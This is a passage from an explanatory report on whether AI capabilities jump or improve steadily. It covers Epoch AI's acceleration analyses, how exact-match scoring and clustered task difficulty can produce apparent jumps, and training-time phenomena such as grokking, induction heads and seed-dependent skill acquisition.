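To test whether the index had sped up, Epoch AI fitted the 17 records with a straight line and with a line that bends once. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The index grew 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% acceleration. With the usual penalties for extra parameters, the data favor the bent line by about 6 to 1 under one criterion and 13 to 1 under another.

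Seventeen data points are too few to pin down the size or date of the speed-up. When Epoch AI refitted the line to resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 times to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not test a curve that steepens gradually.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a separate and broader analysis. It compared eight curves, some of them smooth, on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. For each curve, Epoch AI fitted the data up to some date, checked the prediction for the following six months, and then moved the date forward. It repeated the work with the data prepared in four ways:

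- only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out
- only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day, held flat until a new record
- the best score on each day, with a straight line drawn between one record and the next

The last version guards against mistaking more frequent model releases for faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

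On the first three measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models learn in training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that their line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

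Independent evidence supports the step. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, far outscored its likely predecessor GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions without using much more computing power in training. The gain came from a new kind of training, a known cause whose effect is about the size of the step.

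The step may also explain why the bend in the earlier analysis falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. That analysis fitted a line that can change slope but cannot jump, so the closest it can come to matching a sudden rise is to start climbing too early.

After a trend's slope changes, an observer who keeps using the old trend will see a jump in every new release. GPT-5 scored 150, which is nine or ten points above the early trend line extended to August 2025, but almost exactly on the line that accounts for the change in slope.

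A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

Methods that try to detect a speed-up soon after it begins deserve more caution than these retrospective tests. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a similar method usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, if scores had moderate scatter and all models sped up. It also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that the pace had doubled by only about 2.6. On the real data, the method found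 a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under its threshold of two.

### Whether the indices share one artifact

Agreement among three measures is weaker evidence if they all have the same flaw. Companies train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that models also influence benchmarks, because people design benchmarks to separate the best current models. Since 2024, new benchmarks have concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis estimates that they also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. An index that increasingly measures what companies train for could rise faster even if broader ability kept growing at the same pace.

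Lewis finds a similar pattern in METR's tests, which combine a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. Scores begin to rise faster at about the point where models have mastered the short set. If the change from short to longer tasks explains why METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, that fall does not independently confirm the acceleration in the ECI.

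Lewis calls the evidence for this account far from conclusive. The index estimates a separate slope for every benchmark, so sharper tests should create a false acceleration only if the new benchmarks also differ in the shape of their curves or in the abilities they test. The straight line on WeirdML V2 doesn't favor either account, because both predict it. Epoch AI attributes the line to a lack of targeted training, while Lewis attributes it to WeirdML V2 being a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. A better test would be to refit the index using only the benchmarks that existed before each model came out.

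Even if companies train for what the benchmarks test, much of the gain is real. A model that solves more mathematics problems and writes more working programs has improved at mathematics and programming. Some of the gain also extends to tasks that companies probably did not train for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game. On a test of building large programs from scratch, they also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

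It is still unclear how far such gains extend to work that a computer cannot easily mark. Epoch AI raises the possibility that benchmark scores rise together only because companies work on each area separately before a release. In that case, a jump in one area would be weak evidence of progress in areas the companies had neglected.

### In which direction forecasts have erred

Ho and colleagues also tested a simple forecast by fitting a straight line to the records up to the start of September 2024, extending it by a year, and comparing it with the models that then came out. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately picked the hardest moment to forecast from, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a record after that was a reasoning model.

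This is one test of a mechanical forecast, made after the fact, so it is weak evidence of how well people predict. But any forecast that extends a trend can make the same error, because it doesn't account for methods that nobody has introduced yet. Grace erred in the same direction. After expanding the study of technological trends, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than they had seemed, though still not very common.

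The error was also small enough that an observer who kept updating the trend on a broad index would have been only mildly surprised by the largest known change of method in those four years.

### A range for the base rate

A defensible estimate is that about 1% to 10% of record-setting releases are real jumps. The arrival of reasoning models is one well-supported jump among the 17 records on the index, or 6%. Including GPT-3.5, whose score is imprecise, raises the rate to 12%. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of at least one such jump among 17 records would be only 3%. Rates above 10% are harder to rule out with so few cases. The low end is close to AI Impacts' 1.4%, which is too high for jumps equal to a century of progress and too low for smaller ones.

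The right figure depends on the test. Narrow measures jumped more often in AI Impacts' data, so the figure for a single benchmark on one skill should be near the top of the range or even above it, while the figure for a broad index should be lower.

If the other inputs of the invented example stay the same, the probability that the gain is real after the score is about 35% with a base rate of 1%, and 84% with a base rate of 10%. Given the history of AI progress, a jump's rarity alone therefore does not justify treating it as almost certainly an error, but that history does not show that the gain is real either.

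Real jumps are probably becoming more frequent. Six of the 17 records came in the 28 months before the bend in April 2024, and 11 in the 20 months after it. If the share of records that are jumps stayed the same, jumps became about two and a half times as frequent. That share could also rise if AI systems speed up AI research, which Ho and colleagues mention as a possible cause of faster progress. More frequent releases work against this, because they divide the same progress into smaller steps.

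## How scoring rules turn steady improvement into a jump

A model that improves steadily can still show a jump in its score if the scoring rule gives no credit for partly right answers. The jump can occur without a faulty test or a sudden gain in ability. Researchers worked out the details in a dispute over emergent abilities.

### Abilities that seemed to arrive at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The paper plots scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In eight examples from five model families, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rise well above it.

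One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Small GPT-3 models score close to zero, and the score rises sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models show the same pattern, but their score rises at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models below a certain level of compute did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times that level did far better.

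Flat scores were a poor guide to how well a larger model would do. The largest GPT-3 model was no better than chance at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which was about three times the size, later scored above chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

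The model size needed to beat chance also varied between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

They also saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. Exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, could hide small improvements. On six BIG-bench tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss fell with model size even among small models whose scores were stuck near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

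### Why exact match stays low and then climbs

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed the scoring explanation into a mathematical model and tested it. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

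exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

Token edit distance, by contrast, gives partial credit by counting the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the only errors are wrong tokens, its average is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. The table compares the two rules for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
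|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, errors per answer fall by three and exact match rises by 11 percentage points. From there to the last row, exact match rises by almost 80 points, even though errors fall by less than two.

How fast the score climbs depends on how fast *p* improves. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, −ln *p*, falls smoothly as models grow, as experiments on scaling have generally found. When errors are rare, this loss is nearly the same as the error rate. Under the formula, halving the loss changes the exact-match score to its square root, whatever the length of the answer. If each release halved the loss, the scores might be 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. Someone who tested these models on 100 questions would probably see few or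 no correct answers from the first two and then a rapid rise.

This also limits how large a jump the scoring rule can explain. Halving the loss can add at most 25 percentage points, when it raises a score from 25% to 50%. For a score to rise from 10% to 80% in one release, the loss per token would have to fall to about a tenth of what it was, which would be a large improvement under any scoring rule.

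Longer answers delay the rise in score. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, calculate the delay for answers with several fields that must all be right. If the error per field is inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size, requiring ten correct fields instead of one delays the rise until models are about 100 times as large.

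The formula's weakest assumption is that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge does not hold. Suppose a model gets 90% of its tokens right on ten-token answers. The formula gives an exact-match score of 35%. But if the model either understands a problem or doesn't, it might get every token right in 90% of the answers and every token wrong in the rest, and exact match would be 90%. Exact match would then rise as fast as token accuracy, so the scoring rule would not explain a jump. If instead every answer contains exactly one wrong token, exact match is zero.

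Errors in real answers tend to bunch together, since a mistake early in a calculation often spoils the later steps. Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. If the model gets 99% of tokens right on half the tasks and 81% on the other half, its average is 90%, but its exact-match score is 51%. Real scores should therefore usually start rising earlier and rise less steeply than the formula predicts.

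### Rescoring old jumps and making new ones

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had four models from the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, it improved gradually.

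They then generated more questions, because a small test cannot reliably detect a low success rate. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With the larger samples, even the smallest model did better than chance, and exact match fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. Since both curves came from the same answers, only the scoring rule can explain their difference. But four models are too few to show the exact shape of either curve.

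The second test was a survey of BIG-bench, which uses 39 main scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps with a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. They found possible jumps under at most five of the 39 rules. In a separate list that Wei compiled by hand, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results use those two rules, because widely used rules would account for most of the jumps anyway. Chance could also produce some jumps, since about 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 model families make up to 88,000 combinations.

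Wei and colleagues object that jumps also occur without long answers. The common use of multiple-choice grade may help explain those jumps. This metric gives a model full credit on a question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. If that probability rises from 24% to 28% while the strongest wrong option stays at 26%, the grade goes from zero to one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, would barely change. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's jumps with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. But a single question has little effect on a whole test's score, so the score jumps this way only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

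For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They produced similar curves with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got every character in a group right.

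The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that large language models have emergent abilities. The most direct evidence is the rescored answers, which cover a few tasks and models that are now old. Alpay and Alakkad found the same pattern in more recent models, though none were among the strongest. On a task whose answers have several fields, exact match stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

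An observer who knows that a test is all-or-nothing should therefore be less surprised by a jump and treat it as weaker evidence of both a mistake and a breakthrough. In the invented bookkeeping example, a real gain and a gross error were about equally probable after a score of 79, because steady progress, assumed to follow a straight line, had only one chance in 2,000 of producing it. Suppose instead that each task required ten correct entries, and that this raised the chance to one in 20. The probabilities after the score would then be 60% for steady progress, 21% for an unusually large gain and 19% for a gross error.

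### When only a complete answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that exact match is often what people care about, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei accepts that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but argues that partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help to measure whether the model can add. Koyejo takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, which gives the example that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Both are right, because partial credit helps to show how close the model is to learning addition and exact match shows whether anyone can rely on its sums.

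The same is true of computer programs. A program with one wrong line out of ten may not run. If a model's chance of writing each line correctly rises from 80% to 95%, the share of ten-line programs that work rises from 11% to 60%, under the same independence assumption. A user who could not rely on the model before may now save time with it, even though it improved only moderately at writing single lines. The jump in exact match reflects this gain in usefulness, but it is a poor measure of how fast the model learned.

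*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the way steady improvement can produce a jump in scores to an athlete training to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach one meter. According to the essay, such thresholds matter because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a chain to succeed.

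The value of an almost correct answer depends on who receives it. A programmer who can find the wrong line in a minute gets most of the benefit of a working program, while someone who can't read code may get none. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule may depend on human preferences, but knew of no studies of whether people's judgments also have a sharp threshold.

In these cases the score is correct, and the error is concluding that the model learned suddenly. The low scores before the jump can be just as misleading. A series of models can all score zero even as the share of tokens they get right rises from half to 80%. An observer who relied on those zeros would underestimate every model in the series and have no warning that fully correct answers were close.

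Partial credit can in principle give that warning, but only if someone chooses the scoring rule before seeing the jump. Any rising curve becomes a straight line on a suitably stretched scale, so finding a smooth measure afterward proves little. Wei wrote in his reply that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could extrapolate it from small models and use it to predict a large model's exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities are in that sense still unpredictable.

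Researchers may not know how to divide a task into steps until a model can do the task. For example, the number of separate ideas a mathematical proof needs is not obvious beforehand, unlike the number of digits in the answer to a sum. An observer could then know that the score will eventually rise steeply, but not at what model size.

Scoring also does not explain every jump, since some remain under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports this with the Brier score. A jump can also come from both the scoring and a real change in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how a model might gradually learn several prerequisites and then combine them in a new way, while the benchmark shows only the final change from failing to passing. A sharp rise in the score is therefore not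 enough to tell whether the cause is the scoring, the model, or both.

### Many tasks at the same difficulty

A benchmark can also jump when many of its tasks are about equally hard, even if its scoring rule gives partial credit. Suppose two benchmarks each have 100 tasks spread across ten levels of difficulty. The first has ten tasks at each level, while the second has 55 at level six and five at each of the others. Each new model release solves every task up to one level higher than the last release did.

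| Release | Tasks spread evenly | Tasks clustered at level six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 70% | 85% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% |

Release six gains 55 points on the second benchmark, although it improved by exactly as much as every other release. Progress then seems to slow down. Someone who sees only this benchmark might wrongly announce a breakthrough and then wrongly announce that progress has stalled. Real models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, which would spread the rise over several releases.

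According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and its designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Tasks can also cluster in difficulty unintentionally, because designers trying to separate the best current models add many tasks near the level those models have reached. The next good model may then pass many of them at once.

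Tasks with many steps make the scale even steeper, because small differences at each step compound. Lewis applies the same power law to METR's tests and treats a long software task as a chain of short actions that must all succeed. If one model completes 98% of single actions and another completes 99%, their success rates on tasks of 50 actions would be about 36% and 61%. This could explain why scores on METR's tests began to rise faster once models had mastered the short tasks.

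### No agreed unit of capability

To say that a model's ability jumped, and not just its score, we need a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of ability. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one student gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

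Comparing different tests is no easier. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, an older exam, but that there is no obvious way to say how much harder.

The common scale that Ho and colleagues built to compare models across many benchmarks may not solve this problem. Lewis objects that the distances on the scale come from the assumption that all benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve of the same form. A straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the data about equally well. Changing the assumed curve would leave the long-term trend much the same but could alter the gap between two particular models, which is what a claim about a jump depends on.

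Chess ratings have a more natural unit, because the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. But these odds don't fully capture skill. The best chess programs never lose to humans, but Lewis notes that people would hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess, since their unbeaten record is partly due to humans making clear mistakes that the programs don't make.

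The two critics disagree about METR's time horizons. The essay on the Y-axis problem treats them as one of the few measures with a natural unit, because time means the same thing outside the test. Lewis accepts that minutes are real units of time but denies that they are units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counts as an equal step, the same measurements make the update worth about 1.3 steps, or some five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

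Lewis prefers the second reading because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics student may solve in an hour a problem that would take a beginner weeks of study, and few people would say the student is a hundred times as able. But Lewis allows that time could be the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating how much paid work a model can do.

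Even without an agreed unit of capability, scores can put models in a rough order, and stretching the scale doesn't change that order. Observers can also make exact, checkable claims about particular tasks, such as "The model now completes 80% of these software repairs, up from 40%." But they need a unit to claim that "AI ability doubled", because the same scores could otherwise support a much larger or smaller figure.

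## Abrupt changes that really happen in training

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring rules explain some jumps. But models do learn some skills quickly during training, and researchers can sometimes find the part of the network that changed.

### A threshold that partial credit does not remove

Early work on emergent abilities compared models by size or training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compares them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less.

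Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested each model about every 43 billion tokens. On all 12 of their benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then their scores began to climb.

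To find out whether the scoring rule was responsible, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two ways that give partial credit. One was the average probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, summed over all the options:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*y*ᵢⱼ − *ŷ*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *ŷ*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option *j* of question *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. If a model can't tell which of four options is correct and gives each a probability of 25%, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it instead gives one option a probability of 100%, it scores 0 when that option is correct and 2 when it is not, or 1.5 on average. The Brier score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because a model becomes less overconfident. The score did fall before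 the loss reached the threshold of 2.2, but it became better than guessing only after the loss passed that point. The trend in the probability of the correct option changed at the same point.

This is good evidence that scoring alone does not explain the thresholds on those two exams. But the researchers did not rescore GSM8K, which they marked by exact match, so its threshold could still come from the scoring. Scores also rise gradually after the threshold, so they appear to jump only when someone tests one model well before it and the next one well after it. The 2.2 figure applies only to models trained on similar text that is split into tokens the same way. Even then, equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally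 well but differed greatly in what they could do.

Such thresholds may arise because a network has limited capacity. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds remained when the researchers measured loss, which gives partial credit. The researchers attribute them to the way training uses a network's capacity wherever it reduces the overall loss most, so that rare facts get almost none until they are common enough or the network is large enough.

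A test score can stay flat as models grow while results on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. Suppose five successive sizes score 30, 40, 30, 50 and 70% on the easy half of a test and 20, 10, 20, 25 and 30% on the hard half. The overall score is 25% for the first three sizes, then 37.5% and 50%. According to Wu and Lo, scores start to rise sharply when results on easy questions begin their steady improvement, so an abrupt change in the overall score can occur because two opposite trends no longer cancel out.

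### How a skill can build up before it shows

The best-understood sudden change is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to solve new ones only much later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews the research on it. In the standard experiment, a small network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on some of the possible sums and soon gets them all right, while doing little better than chance on the rest. After a long period with almost no visible change, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply.

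In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after the change:

1. It represents each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand.
2. It combines the two angles with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which give the angle of the sum.
3. It compares that angle with the angle of every possible answer. The score for an answer is the cosine of the difference, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two match.
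4. It does this for several hands that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores.

The last step makes the correct answer stand out. On a 12-hour clock, a hand that turns 30 degrees per hour gives the correct answer a score of 1 and each neighboring answer a score of 0.87. Adding the scores from another hand that turns 150 degrees per hour gives the correct answer a total of 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.

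Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished mechanism, they measured how much of it was present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The mechanism had grown gradually throughout the time that accuracy was flat, but it had no visible effect because the network still relied on memorized answers, which are useless for new sums. Accuracy rose when the new mechanism became dominant and training removed the memorizing parts.

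Gradual growth inside a network can produce a sudden change in its answers. Suppose that on each unseen sum, the new mechanism adds some support to the correct answer, while the memorizing parts add support averaging 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to a wrong answer. The network gives whichever answer has more support.

| Support for the correct answer | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|
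| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 98% |

The support grows by the same amount in every row, but nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes in the last two. In the real experiments, the jump remains even with partial credit, because the loss on unseen sums also stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. The loss stays high while the network relies on memorized answers, since it then gives high probability to wrong answers on new sums.

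The usual explanation for the switch is that the general method can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than memorizing can. Training in these experiments penalizes large weights, which slowly favors the general method. If this explanation is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing when its training continues on far fewer examples, and experiments confirmed this.

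Grokking shows that a hidden skill can grow steadily while every test score stays flat. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which train on vast amounts of text rather than repeatedly on a small set of sums. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings transfer. Measures of hidden progress have also helped little with forecasting so far, because researchers usually design them after studying the finished mechanism.

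### Sudden changes within one training run

Language models go through similar changes, and the most thoroughly studied one involves induction heads. An attention head is a part of a model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a model reads the sequence A B C A B and must predict the next token. An earlier head labels each token with the one before it, so C carries the label "after B". At the final B, an induction head looks for a token labeled "after B", finds C, and predicts it. The induction head is useless until the earlier head has formed.

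In the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change. The overall loss showed only a small bump. When the researchers built the first head's function into the network, the improvement came earlier in deep models and also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never show it. This is strong evidence that the formation of induction heads caused the improvement.

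In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of change in Pythia, a family of small language models with many copies saved during training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs differed in their random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. In one task, the model read the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to predict the 9.

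The probability a model assigned to the correct digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing varied by random seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned the task. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model's first successful checkpoint into the failed checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint had failed mostly because it attended to the wrong positions.

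A second experiment by Baherwani and colleagues suggests why a network can suddenly learn where to look. A one-layer network read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A network that attends to only two of the three does no better than a coin flip, because the third can always reverse the answer. Only one of the 560 possible sets of three helps with a given output bit, so the task gives no partial credit under any scoring rule. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network found the right bits for another output. When the researchers steered its attention toward the right bits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

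These models are tiny by current standards, and copying a sequence is a very simple skill. But Barez and colleagues cite related findings for other skills. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that the parts of a model that recall facts formed while its factual knowledge was on a plateau, and that rapid improvement followed. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples whose loss changed in similar ways, and found that a model had learned some concepts abruptly with no visible change in the overall loss curve.

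A sudden change in a model's behavior can come from many gradual changes inside it. In a controlled experiment from 2024, Singh and colleagues found that many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A team could therefore look for the component responsible for a real jump and find only gradual changes.

### Identical training runs that end differently

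Seeds affect whether a model learns a skill, as well as when. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 copies of a small network at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. The share of successful networks generally rose smoothly with size.

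Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with a different seed each time. The smaller model gave these results:

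- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored near 0% on MMLU, because the models did not give their answers in the required format.
- With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

With 10% MMLU questions, the larger model scored around 25% or better in every run. Random guessing also gives 25%, so much of this jump is learning to answer with a valid option rather than learning the subjects. The runs still formed two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed one (*p* < 0.001). But the general training loss of the same 80 runs did form a single group, so someone watching only that loss would not have seen that some runs had failed.

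When an experimenter trains only one model of each size, a smooth rise in the chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose that a successful run scores 80% and a failed run 10%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most likely single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 10% |
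| 4 | 60% | 52% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| 6 | 95% | 76.5% | 80% |

With one run per size, there is a 55% chance that the scores show a single clean jump from 10% to 80%, at a size that depends on luck. In nearly all other cases, at least one larger model does worse than a smaller one.

In this example, the model that scores 80% has the skill, and its score is correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the skill requires a model of size 4, because a model of size 3 would have learned it in two runs out of five. Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size for long addition, since networks with a single layer never managed it, however wide they were. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

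It is unclear how much luck matters for the largest models. The Qwen experiment only retrained damaged copies of finished models on a small amount of text. Barez and colleagues report that van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared full training runs and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of the seed, although a few runs differed substantially. Larger models also succeed more reliably in all of these studies. The seed may affect whether a model learns skills at the limit of its ability, but probably not skills well within it.

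### No sharp transition across thousands of models

The most direct evidence against sharp thresholds comes from a 2025 study by Kun Sun and Rong Wang, which Berti and colleagues summarize. Sun and Wang argued that the case for sudden jumps relied on a few famous models. They analyzed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores depended on model size, but the curves were continuous and sometimes wavy, with no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones.

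The study is strong evidence that there is no particular size at which models in general suddenly jump. It is much weaker evidence about any single family of models, because pooling families can hide their individual thresholds. If every family had a sharp threshold, and these thresholds were spread evenly over the six doublings between 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, the share of models above their own threshold would rise by about 17 percentage points with each doubling, and the pooled curve would show no jump.

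The method also favors smooth results. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same 1,186 models, explains that the statistical model represents the effect of size with smooth terms, which can produce a steep curve but not a discontinuous one. The data also contain fewer than 1,186 independent cases. According to Sun and colleagues, 63% of the models were fine-tuned, meaning they were existing models that had been trained further, and 54% belonged to the Llama family. Half had fewer than about 6.6 billion parameters.

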